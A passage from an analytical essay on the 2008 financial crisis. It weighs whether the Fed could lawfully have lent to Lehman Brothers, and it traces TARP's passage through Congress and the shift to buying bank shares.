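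Hardly anyone disputes that Lehman met the first two conditions. The dispute is about the third, because the statute does not specify what kind of collateral the Fed must take or how much. No court had interpreted that condition, and the Fed had little experience applying it. Its loans under the clause totaled $1.5 million between 1932 and 1936, and it made no more until March 2008. The clause also did not require the borrower to be solvent until Congress added that requirement in 2010.

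The Fed's own lawyers read the statute's collateral requirement generously. Scott Alvarez, general counsel of the Board of Governors, told the congressional inquiry into the crisis that "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid." In an October 2008 memo on a new program that bought companies' short-term debt, his staff called the Reserve Bank's discretion "extremely broad" and said it could even accept collateral worth less than the loan when it was made. The memo was written a few weeks after Lehman failed, so it does not prove what the lawyers would have advised on 14 September, but the wording of the statute had not changed.

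The Bear Stearns loans show what collateral satisfied the New York Fed in practice. The first loan, of $12.9 billion, was backed by $13.8 billion of securities, a cushion of about 7 percent. It went through JPMorgan, which could borrow from the Fed as an ordinary bank. To support JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns that weekend, the Fed lent $29 billion under Section 13(3) and accepted a thinner cushion. It would have lost money if the real estate assets behind that loan had lost more than about 3 percent of their value.

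The Fed used the clause the same weekend to open the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which made overnight loans to the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed, including the large investment banks. If a repo lender refused to renew a loan, the investment bank could borrow against the same securities from the Fed. The Fed lent a little less than the securities were worth, a difference known as a haircut. At first it accepted only securities with fairly good credit ratings. On 14 September it widened the list to nearly everything that repo lenders took, including shares, low-rated bonds and whole loans. Lehman was already eligible, and lending it more would not have required another Board vote.

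### From the Barclays talks to the AIG loan

Lehman had roughly $22 billion of usable cash on Tuesday 9 September and $1.4 billion on Friday. That evening Paulson opened a meeting of Wall Street chief executives at the New York Fed by telling them there would be no public money for Lehman. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the congressional inquiry that officials asked the executives to finance the assets a buyer would refuse, and to prepare for a bankruptcy on Monday in case no buyer came forward (Baxter 2010, *Too Big to Fail*).

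Bank of America dropped out on Saturday and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, which left Barclays as the only potential buyer. By Sunday the executives had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's assets, but the New York Fed also insisted that Barclays guarantee Lehman's trading debts immediately, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, which would have taken 30 to 60 days. British regulators would not waive the vote, and the deal collapsed.

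That afternoon Baxter told Lehman's executives that the parent company would get no Fed support and should file for bankruptcy by midnight. But the Fed would keep Lehman's New York brokerage open for a while. The New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* explains that the brokerage had $87 billion of overnight repos, and JPMorgan would have had to repay those lenders on Monday morning without knowing whether they would lend again that night. Lehman's parent filed at 1:45 a.m. on Monday. The brokerage borrowed $28 billion from the PDCF that day and $20 billion on each of the next two days.

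AIG was running out of cash at the same time. A group of firms led by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan drafted a $75 billion loan on Monday but withdrew that evening, partly because of the panic that followed Lehman's bankruptcy. On Tuesday the Board of Governors invoked Section 13(3) and approved an $85 billion credit line. AIG pledged all its assets, paid 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and gave the government about 80 percent of its shares. Three weeks later the Fed added $38 billion.

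### Why the officials say they could not lend

Bernanke argued in 2009 that Lehman's collateral "fell well short" of what a sufficiently large loan required, and that the firm's failure was therefore "unavoidable". A year later he told the inquiry that officials could have saved Lehman only by "breaking the law". Geithner and both general counsels have also said the collateral was insufficient.

Baxter made the most detailed case that the Fed could not lawfully have saved Lehman. When Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's debts, people asked why the Fed did not guarantee them itself until the shareholders had voted. Baxter answered that this would have been a "naked" guarantee, unsecured and unlimited in amount, which the Fed had no power to give. He added that it would have encouraged everyone involved to take advantage of it. Barclays could have waited to see whether Lehman recovered and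 walked away if it did not, and Lehman's shareholders could have rejected the merger while the government stood behind their firm. His argument is persuasive, but the case for a rescue does not depend on such a guarantee.

He also rejected a loan to Lehman's parent company as "not viable", saying that the Fed would have been lending into "a classic run" and that the parent's creditors would have used every legal means to protect themselves. These are reasons to expect the loan to fail, but they don't show that it would have been illegal, and the PDCF existed to handle runs by short-term lenders. He said AIG was different because its sound insurance businesses secured every dollar lent. The New York Fed held the share certificates in its vault.

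It is hard to judge whether AIG's collateral was safer than Lehman's. AIG owned its insurance subsidiaries outright, so they had no market price, and the Fed had to estimate what a buyer might pay during a panic. Ball thinks they may have been worth less than the loan. Much of the collateral Lehman could have pledged consisted of securities that lenders had accepted every day until that week, although some of it was very hard to sell. The Fed was evidently willing to accept a rough estimate for AIG's collateral on Tuesday.

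### What the records show about the decision

Ball argues that officials had the legal authority to make the loan and that a lack of authority was not why they refused it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since officials could have had the authority but refused the loan because they believed they lacked it.

For the first, he relies on documents subpoenaed by the congressional inquiry and Lehman's court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. Fed staff had been discussing a loan to Lehman since the summer. A memo sent to Geithner on 11 July described how the Fed could replace a dealer's repo lenders, and even its clearing bank, if they pulled out. It included the possibility that the PDCF might have to accept every kind of repo collateral, as it did two months later. On 10 September Geithner asked staff to work out three options, including one in which the Fed would replace Lehman's repo lenders.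 A planning memo from around the same time suggested support lasting "Two months to a year". Its section on legal questions listed the approvals a deal would need, but the memo contained nothing about whether a loan would be legal or whether Lehman had adequate collateral.

Bernanke's first public explanation also did not mention a legal barrier. On 23 September he told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first said on 7 October, after Congress had passed EESA, that Lehman's collateral was inadequate. If the Fed had let Lehman fail because it lacked the legal power to save it, the September hearing was the obvious place to say so, since Bernanke was there to support a request for new powers. He told the inquiry in 2010 that he regretted not having been "more straightforward". But an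 official trying to stop a panic would have had good reason not to announce that the Fed lacked the power to act, so the omission is suspicious but not conclusive.

Bernanke testified that the New York Fed had analyzed Lehman's finances and found its need for cash "much greater" than its collateral. The inquiry's commissioners then wrote to ask him for that analysis and for the size of the shortfall in dollars. Ball reports that Bernanke answered neither question. Baxter was no more specific, telling the commissioners that a loan to the parent company "was never seriously considered".

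Documents are an incomplete record of a weekend that officials spent mostly in meetings and on the phone. Some staff also had doubts about lending to Lehman. Patrick Parkinson, a senior economist at the Board, was optimistic about PDCF lending on 13 July, but a week later he warned Bernanke and others that it would not ensure Lehman's survival and "would be a gamble". Doubts like his might have grown by September. But his doubts were about whether the loan would succeed, and two years should have been enough time for the Fed to find any estimate of the collateral that had been made.

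Officials also narrowed Lehman's options that Sunday. Its London brokerage expected to be $4.5 billion short on Monday morning, and the parent company had guaranteed many of its debts. The Fed refused to let the London brokerage borrow from the PDCF, although a week later it allowed the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch to do so. After that refusal, Lehman's New York brokerage tried to borrow enough for both, using collateral gathered from the rest of the group, but the Fed would accept only assets that had been on the New York brokerage's own books on Friday. Ball found no clear explanation for this rule. It may have been meant to protect the parent's creditors from losing assets hours before a bankruptcy, but that purpose makes sense only if officials had already decided on bankruptcy.

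### How much Lehman needed and how much it could pledge

Ball's simplest calculation assumes the worst possible run. Lehman reported assets of $600 billion and liabilities of $572 billion on 31 August. Of those liabilities, $115 billion was unsecured debt that was not due for at least a year, so its holders could not join the run. If all the other creditors demanded their money, Lehman would need to borrow $457 billion from the Fed. Repaying them would leave it with no secured lenders, so it could pledge all its assets to the Fed. Other banks that had examined the books thought the assets were overvalued by $15–30 billion. Subtracting the full $30 billion leaves $570 billion in collateral, which is $113 billion, or about 25 percent, more than the loan.

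A real run would probably have been smaller, so Ball also estimated what Lehman needed to stay open for the four weeks from 15 September. He assumed that lenders would keep renewing repos backed by government securities, as they mostly did for the New York brokerage. Lehman had up to $80 billion of other securities in repos. About 90 percent of those loans, backed by $72 billion of securities, would come due within four weeks. Lenders had advanced about 92 cents for each dollar of securities, so Lehman would have to repay $66 billion. The table compares this and the other drains on its cash with the assets that the PDCF accepted after 14 September.

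| Cash needed over four weeks | $ billion | Assets the PDCF would accept | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repos not renewed | 66 | Mortgages and mortgage securities | 55.0 |
| Collateral demanded on derivatives | 9 | Corporate bonds and loans | 41.7 |
| Commitments to lend | 8 | Publicly traded shares | 26.0 |
| Unsecured debt falling due | 6 | Money market instruments | 4.6 |
| Less cash on hand | −1 | Municipal bonds | 3.5 |
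| **Total** | **88** | **Total** | **130.8** |

After the parent's bankruptcy, the Fed lent to Lehman's New York brokerage with a haircut of 16.7 percent on most collateral, compared with 6.5–9.1 percent for other dealers on comparable securities. At 16.7 percent, $130.8 billion of assets would have raised $109 billion, $21 billion more than Lehman needed.

That margin is sensitive to the estimates. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support*, in Ball's later book (2018), lowers the need to $84 billion and the eligible collateral to at least $114 billion. With the same haircut, the collateral would raise $95 billion, so the surplus falls to $11 billion. These figures also rely on Lehman's own valuations, and the banks that reviewed its books for the New York Fed thought it had overvalued residential property assets by about $8 billion. Subtracting that from the collateral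 before the haircut leaves a surplus of about $4 billion. Subtracting the whole $30 billion of overvaluation would produce a shortfall of $14 billion, but that is too severe, because much of it was in private equity and property projects that are not on the list of eligible collateral.

A four-week loan would therefore have been adequately secured, but by a modest margin that could have disappeared if the panic had driven prices down further. The worst-case calculation gives a much larger margin, but it assumes that the Fed could have taken collateral from the entire group. Lehman consisted of 36 corporate entities in several countries, and regulations prevented the parent from using its brokerages' cash reserves. Gathering the collateral in one night would have been difficult even with the Fed's help.

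In May 2008, New York Fed staff simulated a run on Lehman like the one on Bear Stearns. In the simulation, Lehman started with $37 billion of cash and lost $104 billion, including $88 billion in repos, which left it $67 billion short. The simulation assumed no help from the Fed. But Lehman could have pledged the securities behind the lost repos to the Fed and, even with a haircut of 16.7 percent, borrowed at least $73 billion, more than the shortfall.

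### Whether an insolvent Lehman could still have borrowed

Nobody has established whether Lehman was solvent. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) reports that experts from the biggest banks met at the New York Fed on 12 September and could not agree. Ball estimates that Lehman's equity was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion at market prices. He thinks it was probably positive if the assets are valued by the payments they would eventually bring in, because panic had pushed prices too low.

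The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz think that range is optimistic. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, they point out that Lehman had shown its books to possible investors around the world and found no buyer except Barclays. They cite a 2013 estimate by the economists William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that Lehman's net worth was between minus $100 billion and minus $200 billion.

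The lack of a buyer is weak evidence that Lehman was insolvent, because few investors would buy into a solvent firm that might fail in a run the next week. The Cline and Gagnon estimate is stronger evidence, because it implies that the hole in Lehman's balance sheet was far larger than anything the banks reviewing its books had found. The table applies each estimate to the worst-case run, in which Lehman borrows $457 billion from the Fed and repays everyone except the long-term lenders. The bankruptcy examiner's row uses the result his accountants derived from the market prices of Lehman's shares and debt.

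| Estimate of Lehman's net worth | Net worth, $ billion | Assets, $ billion | Left over after repaying the Fed, $ billion | Recovery for long-term lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's own accounts | 28 | 600 | 143 | 100% |
| Bottom of Ball's range | −2 | 570 | 113 | 98% |
| Bankruptcy examiner's accountants | −35 | 537 | 80 | 70% |
| Cline and Gagnon, smaller hole | −100 | 472 | 15 | 13% |
| Cline and Gagnon, larger hole | −200 | 372 | −85 | 0% |

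The Fed would have been repaid in full unless Lehman's net worth was below minus $115 billion, because long-term lenders would have lost their money first. A moderately insolvent Lehman would therefore still have had enough collateral. Insolvency alone doesn't support officials' inference that a loan would have been unlawful. Lehman's liabilities would have had to exceed its assets by more than $115 billion, which is possible on Cline and Gagnon's estimate but on none of the others.

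The last column also illustrates the best objection to lending. As with the imaginary firm after its larger loss, short-term creditors get their money out at the expense of those who remain. Money and Banking argues that choosing winners in this way is a job for elected officials, and that the shortfall may grow in the meantime. Once markets learn that the Fed lends to insolvent firms, any firm that borrows will look insolvent, so healthy firms will avoid borrowing. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern whether a loan would have been wise, and Money and Banking disclaims the expertise to judge the strictly legal question.

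### What the creditors got back

The bankruptcy results seem at first to show that Lehman was deeply insolvent. Bernanke cited a 2010 estimate by the managers of the parent company's estate that it had $57.5 billion of assets against about $365 billion of likely claims. By March 2014 the estate had $86 billion for $304 billion of approved claims, or 28 cents on the dollar.

Ball argues that the bankruptcy itself destroyed most of the missing $218 billion. The estate's managers put the loss from cancelled derivatives at $50–75 billion. The panic cut the value of the New York brokerage's assets by $30 billion in the days before the estate sold most of the business to Barclays. The estate lost another $8–13 billion in the sale because Barclays received that much more in assets than it took on in debts. These losses total $88–118 billion. There are no similar estimates for the parts of the remaining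 $100–130 billion. It would include losses from failed property projects, hurried sales of other subsidiaries, and the confusion after the group's accounting system shut down, when managers did not know for 90 days who owed what to whom.

Cline and Gagnon argue that disorder cannot explain the whole gap, and the unexplained part is about as big as the smaller shortfall they estimate. But because of the parent's guarantees, the claims against it do not correspond neatly to the debts on the group's balance sheet. Ball calls the destruction of value one of the murkiest parts of the story. The recoveries are consistent with a much deeper insolvency than he believes there was, but they cannot show how much collateral was available on 14 September, before that value was destroyed.

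### How much discretion the clause left

Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again* reproduces an exchange about the phrase "to the satisfaction" between Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar, and Philip Wallach, a political scientist who studied the legality of the government's response to the crisis. Conti-Brown calls the idea that Section 13(3) prevented a rescue "pure spin". He argues that the clause gave the Fed broad discretion without being vague, and he sees no obvious way for anyone to challenge a loan in court. Wallach replies that the Fed may lend only against what it "genuinely believes to be sound collateral". Since the Fed judged Lehman deeply insolvent, he thinks it had no power to lend to the firm.

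Conti-Brown is right that the statute's wording is broad, though a loan is not lawful merely because nobody could sue over it. Wallach's reading is more careful and probably closer to how the Fed's lawyers understood their duty. But it makes a loan's legality depend on what officials believed at the time, so the lack of any recorded assessment of the collateral is a legal problem for his argument. If nobody had estimated what Lehman could pledge, nobody genuinely believed it was too little. The New York Times reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had preliminarily found Lehman solvent, but that senior officials did not hear of it.

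The economist Brad DeLong adds a historical argument that does not depend on the statute. When Robert Peel's government limited the Bank of England's power to print notes in 1844, Peel expected that in a crisis someone would "assume a grave responsibility" and go beyond the limit. The Bank did so repeatedly, and governments let it. Peel preferred this to writing an emergency power into law, which would have created moral hazard. By that standard Bernanke should have lent first and sought approval afterwards. Few American lawyers would be comfortable advising this, and the Fed would have had to seek that approval from a Congress that was angry about Bear Stearns. DeLong also thinks the officials' defence makes them look worse, because if they could not support a firm as important as Lehman, they should have had it closed or sold long before September.

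### A power that officials held and did not use

On the available evidence, a secured loan to Lehman was probably lawful, though the collateral left a smaller margin for error than Ball's totals suggest. His claim that the law was not the reason officials didn't lend is better supported. Paulson had ruled out public money before the chief executives met on Friday, and no one has produced an estimate of the collateral made before the bankruptcy.

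Ball identifies Paulson as the main decision maker, even though Section 13(3) gave the choice to the Fed alone. Paulson went to New York and ran the negotiations, Geithner deferred to him, and Bernanke stayed in Washington and received reports. Critics had attacked Paulson over Bear Stearns and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he refused to help Lehman because, in his words, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Officials also misjudged the consequences. Bernanke has since said he knew the failure would be a "catastrophe", but Ball finds no sign of that belief in what Bernanke and his colleagues said just before the failure or at the Fed's policy meeting on 16 September.

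Opposition to bailouts was strong enough to sway a Treasury secretary who needed no votes, so it is easier to believe that members of Congress, who faced an election in November, would have refused him a bank rescue fund in May. But the Lehman case weakens the officials' other claim, that they would have acted if they had held the authority, because they most likely held enough for a first step and did not take it. The power to lend was already 76 years old, but it was no use while the people in charge feared the political backlash from using it or underestimated the damage that would follow from doing nothing.

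A loan would only have given Lehman more time. The firm would still have needed a buyer, new capital or an orderly way to close, as would much of the industry. Money and Banking cites a New York University estimate that American financial firms already had a capital shortfall of more than $900 billion at the end of July. Lehman was not among the ten firms with the largest shortfalls. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz conclude that a rescue would have postponed the worst of the crisis, and that officials' main failure was not persuading Congress to create a proper procedure for failing firms.

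More time would still have helped if officials had used it to go to Congress. Bernanke believes, however, that Congress would never have acted without the failure of a large firm, which a loan to Lehman would have prevented. Paulson never tested whether Congress would act before such a failure. Four days after he told the chief executives that there would be no public money for Lehman, the Fed committed $85 billion to AIG, and two days after that he and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for hundreds of billions of dollars.

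## The $700 billion request and the House vote of 29 September 2008

Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the evening of Thursday 18 September. They warned that the trouble in financial markets severely threatened the economy and asked for authority to buy the assets that made investors doubt the largest financial firms. According to Swagel, they said the economic and financial world seemed to be ending, a message the Treasury had long expected they would have to deliver. They repeated the warning in public hearings on 23 and 24 September.

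Share prices had risen strongly that day, before the meeting began. Swagel attributes the rise to Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator from New York, who said in the afternoon that the Treasury and the Fed were working on a "comprehensive solution". Nobody at the Treasury could work out how much he knew. Paulson had feared for months that a request for powers would frighten investors, but they welcomed this one as long as they expected Congress to agree.

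### Three pages and what Congress added

On Saturday 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill. It would have let the secretary spend $700 billion over two years buying mortgage-related assets, on terms he chose, from any financial institution headquartered in the United States. He would have had to report to Congress and consider market stability and taxpayer protection, but under section 8 his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency".

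A ban on lawsuits made some sense in a panic, since a single court order could have stopped the purchases for weeks. But members were being asked to trust one official with $700 billion, without judicial review, four months before his administration left office. Swagel says the Treasury meant the draft as a starting point, and he calls its brevity a communications mistake that led to later recriminations.

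Congress kept the central idea and attached conditions. It assigned oversight to the Government Accountability Office (its own auditor), a new special inspector general and a congressional panel. Treasury staff soon predicted that more people would oversee TARP than work on it. The Treasury could use $250 billion immediately and another $100 billion without further action by Congress, which kept a say over the remaining $350 billion.

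Most of the bargaining was about executives' pay and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. Members cared most about pay, though they settled for fairly modest limits. Congressional staff insisted that the Treasury receive warrants in every firm that sold it assets, so that taxpayers would share in any recovery.

Swagel objects that warrants in the selling firms made the planned auctions harder to run. If an auction would set the price of a security at $10, a seller that must also hand over warrants worth $2 will ask for $12, and the taxpayer gains nothing. Two banks might offer identical securities, but the warrants would be in different companies, so the Treasury could no longer tell which bid was cheaper. His reasoning assumes that sellers can price their own warrants correctly in a panic. If they undervalued the warrants, taxpayers would have gained.

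Congressional staff also wanted to stop anyone from selling a mortgage security to the Treasury for more than they had paid for it. The limit kept speculators from profiting, but it also discouraged hedge funds from buying these securities from banks before the program opened. Such purchases would have moved the securities off the banks' books sooner.

The negotiations almost collapsed on Thursday 25 September. Leading negotiators announced an outline agreement that day, and President Bush then met the congressional leaders and both presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, at the White House. House Republicans would not support the outline. They wanted the government to insure mortgage assets instead, one of the four options in Kashkari and Swagel's April memo, and the meeting ended in argument. The negotiators later added an insurance program to the bill and finished it over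 the weekend.

### The vote

PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008) reports that leaders released the 110-page bill on Sunday evening. The House voted early on Monday afternoon, so members had less than a day to read it. Barney Frank moved the bill. According to the Congressional Record, the presiding officer judged that the ayes had won the voice vote, and John Linder, a Republican from Georgia, demanded a recorded vote.

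Party leaders kept the 15-minute roll call open for about 40 minutes while they looked for more votes, and members on the House floor called out the latest fall in the Dow Jones index. Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican who had urged his colleagues to support the bill, described the attitude of most of them as "I want this thing to pass, but I want you to vote for it".

The bill failed by 205 votes to 228, according to the Clerk of the House's *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 674* (2008). It would have passed by one vote if 12 of the members who voted no had voted yes. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* gives the result of the second vote, four days later. The table shows both votes alongside the July vote on HERA.

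| House vote | Yes | No | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERA, 23 July | 272 | 152 | 227–3 | 45–149 |
| Rescue bill, 29 September | 205 | 228 | 140–95 | 65–133 |
| Revised rescue bill, 3 October | 263 | 171 | 172–63 | 91–108 |

John Boehner, Roy Blunt and Spencer Bachus had all opposed HERA in July. All three voted for the rescue bill on 29 September, but two-thirds of the Republicans they led or advised voted against it.

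Stocks were already falling as television showed the no votes mounting. The Dow was down about 740 points shortly before trading closed, and the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, lost almost 9 percent that day. Britain took over the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley the same day, under a law its Parliament had passed in February.

### The Senate's additions and the second vote

With the election five weeks away, Congress had been trying to adjourn so that its members could campaign. Instead, the Senate took up the rescue. Because tax bills have to begin in the House, the Senate attached the rescue to a bill the House had already passed. According to Vote Smart, a site that tracks how politicians vote, the original bill dealt with insurance coverage of mental illness and the use of genetic information by insurers and employers.

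The revised bill raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per account, according to The New American. Under the old limit, a small business with $240,000 in one bank had $140,000 uninsured and a good reason to move it at the first rumour of trouble. The new limit covered the full amount. The change directly addressed runs on ordinary banks, and members of Congress could explain it to voters in one sentence.

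Other additions had little to do with the panic. The Senate extended dozens of expiring tax breaks, including one for retired people who donated to charity from their pension accounts, and increased incentives for renewable energy. It raised the income that a married couple could exempt from the alternative minimum tax, a parallel income tax, from $66,250 to $69,950. It also required health insurers that covered mental illness to cover it on the same terms as other conditions. The bill included a write-off for NASCAR racetracks, which Nivola (2008), in *A “Broken” Branch?*, considered acceptable in exchange for passing the rest.

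The Senate passed the package by a wide margin on Wednesday 1 October, and the House took it up on Friday. According to the Congressional Record, one member cited Edmund Burke on a legislator's duty to vote for what he believes is in his constituents' interest, and Mick Jagger on getting what you need. He called the vote "difficult but correct". At least 57 members who had voted no on Monday voted yes. The bill gained 32 Democratic votes and 26 Republican votes, but most Republicans still voted against it.

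### How far the defeat supports the officials

By 29 September Lehman had failed, the Fed had lent $85 billion to AIG, investors had run on money market funds, and regulators had closed Washington Mutual. The president, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both candidates to succeed Bush wanted a bill, but a majority of the House still voted no. So it is very hard to believe that Kashkari and Swagel's $500 billion plan would have won 217 votes in the calmer conditions of April. Of all the votes in 2008, this one best supports the officials' claim about public money.

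It supports Bernanke's stronger version less clearly, because the members who changed their minds did so after a further shock, when falling share prices directly reduced their constituents' savings.

The rescue bill won 20 more Republican votes in September than HERA had in July, but 87 fewer Democratic votes. So the loss of Democrats contributed more to its defeat than a lack of political cover from Republicans. Nivola thinks the most liberal members would have preferred to rescue homeowners with excessive debts rather than Wall Street. HERA had offered homeowners substantial help, and a similar concession might have won over the 12 members needed to pass the bill. But Paulson had presented HERA as a standby power, which he could not do with the September bill.

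Some of the opposition was to how officials had made the request. Nivola cites a Pew survey in which 63 percent of the public, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents, worried that government action would not fix the causes of the problem. He adds that members had too little time to deliberate. Congress had taken six months to write the savings and loan rescue of 1989. He concedes that taking six months, or even six weeks, was out of the question in 2008, but says that acting in six days was also out of the question.

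The House reversed itself within four days, probably mainly because of the visible loss in the stock market. The Senate had also added its tax breaks and the higher deposit insurance. Business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce, along with local car dealers, small banks and AARP, which represents older Americans, pressed for passage once they had time to organize. Obama helped persuade some Democrats. These influences cannot be separated using the vote totals alone, but economists have tried to estimate their effects on individual votes statistically.

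Nivola considers the first vote a protest that was unlikely to be Congress's final decision, an easy judgment to make on 8 October, after the House had reversed itself. Still, the reversal weakens part of Paulson's argument for keeping quiet in the spring. He was right that a refusal would hurt the markets, but this refusal did not last, partly because it hurt them. A defeat in May might also have frightened members into a second vote. But no responsible Treasury secretary would plan for that, and nobody can say whether a fragile investment bank would have survived the wait between votes.

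Swagel believes that, although the request eventually succeeded, the way officials proposed TARP and the sight of Congress struggling with it helped persuade families and companies to stop spending all at once. In February 2008 Treasury staff had predicted that unemployment might reach 6.5 percent or more by the end of the year if financial markets did worse than expected. It reached 7.2 percent in December and 8.1 percent by February 2009. Swagel does not claim to know how much of the rise came from the political drama, and he thinks spending would probably have seized up anyway as more firms weakened. Still, his argument supports standing authority, because officials who already have the power to act do not have to tell the whole country that it faces ruin.

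### From mortgage assets to bank shares

EESA authorized the Treasury to buy "troubled assets", which included mortgages, mortgage securities and any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, decided he needed to buy for financial stability. Bank shares fitted the last category. Swagel notes that even the three-page draft would have allowed some share purchases, because shares issued by mortgage lenders counted as mortgage-related assets.

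Swagel insists that this was no trick and that Paulson fully intended to buy mortgages. American financial firms held about $1 trillion of whole loans and another $1 trillion of mortgage securities and similar products, and in early September $700 billion looked like enough to unfreeze trading in them. Swagel rules out the idea that Paulson could have asked openly for money to buy shares. He writes that such a plan would have won "zero votes" from House Republicans, whose support he thinks Democrats needed as political cover.

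"Zero" is probably an exaggeration, since 65 Republicans supported the first bill despite furious opposition from voters. But his argument is broadly sound. Two-thirds of House Republicans rejected even the purchase of mortgage assets, which was easier to square with their principles than buying shares, and the bill had no votes to spare. He cannot show, however, that the Democrats, who had passed HERA almost alone, would have abandoned a share-buying plan.

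EESA's passage did not calm the markets. The Dow fell 18 percent the following week. The VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect share prices to swing, stood at about 30 on 19 September, 45 on the day the bill became law and 70 a week later. Paulson now came round to buying bank shares, because each dollar would do more to protect a bank against losses. Between Thursday 9 October and Monday 13 October, Treasury staff, regulators and outside lawyers wrote the terms on which the government would invest without private partners.

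The result was the Capital Purchase Program. A bank could sell preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shares, to the Treasury. The limit was 3 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $100 billion of these could raise $3 billion. It would pay the Treasury $150 million a year (5 percent) for five years and $270 million a year (9 percent) after that, and the increase gave it a reason to repay early. The Treasury would also receive warrants to buy $450 million of the bank's ordinary shares. The preferred stock normally carried no vote.

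The bank could keep paying dividends to its other shareholders but could not raise them. It had to limit severance payments for senior executives to three times their base pay and recover bonuses it had paid based on false accounts. Critics complained that the Treasury got much worse terms than Warren Buffett, who had invested in Goldman Sachs in September. Swagel agrees that the Treasury paid more for its stakes than Buffett did, but argues that the government could not force a healthy bank to take its money, so the offer had to be good enough that banks would be unwise to refuse.

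On 13 October Paulson, Bernanke and other officials presented the offer to the heads of the nine largest banks, which held close to half of all American bank assets. All nine accepted, most with little persuasion. The FDIC's guarantee of new bank debt came at the same time. The premium that banks charged one another for one-month loans, which had passed 3 percentage points, later fell to 1 point, still twice its level before Lehman failed. By late January the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions.

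Paulson called off the purchases of mortgage assets on 12 November. Treasury staff estimated that they would need to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference and that auctions would buy only $5–10 billion of securities a month, a pace that would have taken 20 to 40 months. The Treasury had already committed $250 billion of the first $350 billion to the share program, and officials wanted to keep the rest for the next failing firm. So the Treasury never carried out the plan it had described to Congress, which deepened many members' suspicion.

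### Whether credit had frozen

Officials had told Congress that the panic would spread from Wall Street to ordinary businesses. The most direct evidence was in commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to investors to cover wages and other running costs. New issues of paper lasting 80 days or more fell from $13.7 billion on Friday 12 September to $2.4 billion a week later. Some companies told the Treasury that they could not borrow at all and were worried about paying their staff. Swagel found these reports hard to assess, because economists tend to believe that a blue-chip company can always find a lender if it offers a high enough rate.

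Chari, Christiano and Kehoe (2008), three economists associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, accepted in *Facts and Myths about the Financial Crisis of 2008* that the country was in a financial crisis and might face a deep recession. But they argued that three common claims about how the crisis was affecting the wider economy were myths. According to the Baseline Scenario's *Dueling Federal Reserve Banks!* (2008), their position was that lending to the real economy was essentially fine.

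Most accounts of the crisis relied on spreads, the gap between what a company pays to borrow and what the government pays. Chari and colleagues thought the level of rates could be a better guide to the real cost of borrowing. If the government's rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent while a company's spread doubles from 1 point to 2, the company pays 2.5 percent instead of 3. They added that wider spreads might mean riskier projects, which would not by themselves justify a massive intervention. They wanted officials to name the market failure, produce hard evidence for it and explain why their chosen remedy would work.

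The point about spreads is arithmetically correct, but it has limits. If the company in this example expected prices to rise 3 percent a year before the crisis and only 1 percent afterwards, its real cost of borrowing rose from zero to 1.5 percent. Average rates also leave out companies that could not borrow at any interest rate. In the worst week, some rates rose along with their spreads. The overnight rate on commercial paper backed by assets such as loans went from 2.4 percent on 12 September to 5.7 percent on 17 September, while the government's three-month rate fell almost to zero.

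In November, Cohen-Cole, Duygan-Bump and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston replied in *Looking Behind the Aggregates* to a version of the Minneapolis paper that listed four myths. They argued that most of the claims it called myths hold up once the totals are broken down. They objected that the total for bank lending hid a weakening in new loans. Combining the commercial paper of top-rated companies with that of slightly lower-rated ones hid the second group's trouble, and combining all maturities hid how much borrowers were relying on very short loans. A company that renews its debt every morning may owe as much as before, but is now exposed to the kind of run that ruined Bear Stearns.

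Total lending can rise while new lending collapses. For example, a bank might have $100 billion of loans, and in a normal quarter its customers repay $10 billion and take out $10 billion of new loans. Then new loans fall 47 percent, to $5.3 billion, while nervous companies draw $6 billion on credit lines the bank had promised them earlier. The bank's total rises to $101.3 billion, although a company that needs a new loan is much less likely to get one.

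The 47 percent comes from Ivashina and Scharfstein's *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2009), which compared new loans to large American borrowers in the last quarter of 2008 with those in the quarter before. New loans were down 79 percent from the peak of the credit boom in the second quarter of 2007. Swagel cites earlier work by the same two economists showing that companies did draw on their credit lines as a precaution that autumn.

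These figures show that the Boston economists were right on the narrower point that the totals concealed a sharp fall in new lending. They don't fully refute the Minneapolis paper. New loans for working capital and equipment fell by only 14 percent in that last quarter, and some of the decline must reflect companies that no longer wanted to invest. Companies with credit lines could still borrow, so lending had not frozen in the usual sense of the word. The squeeze was worst for borrowers who needed new credit or relied on commercial paper.

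The fourth-quarter figures did not yet exist when the House voted on 29 September. Members had market prices, warnings from two officials and a plan that many academic economists were publicly attacking. Swagel believes he published the only detailed public defense of the plan, in a post on Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw's blog four days before the vote. The Treasury had concentrated on the 535 members of Congress and done little to explain the danger to the voters who were calling them. Swagel accepts the criticism that it did not try hard enough.

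## What explains how members of Congress voted

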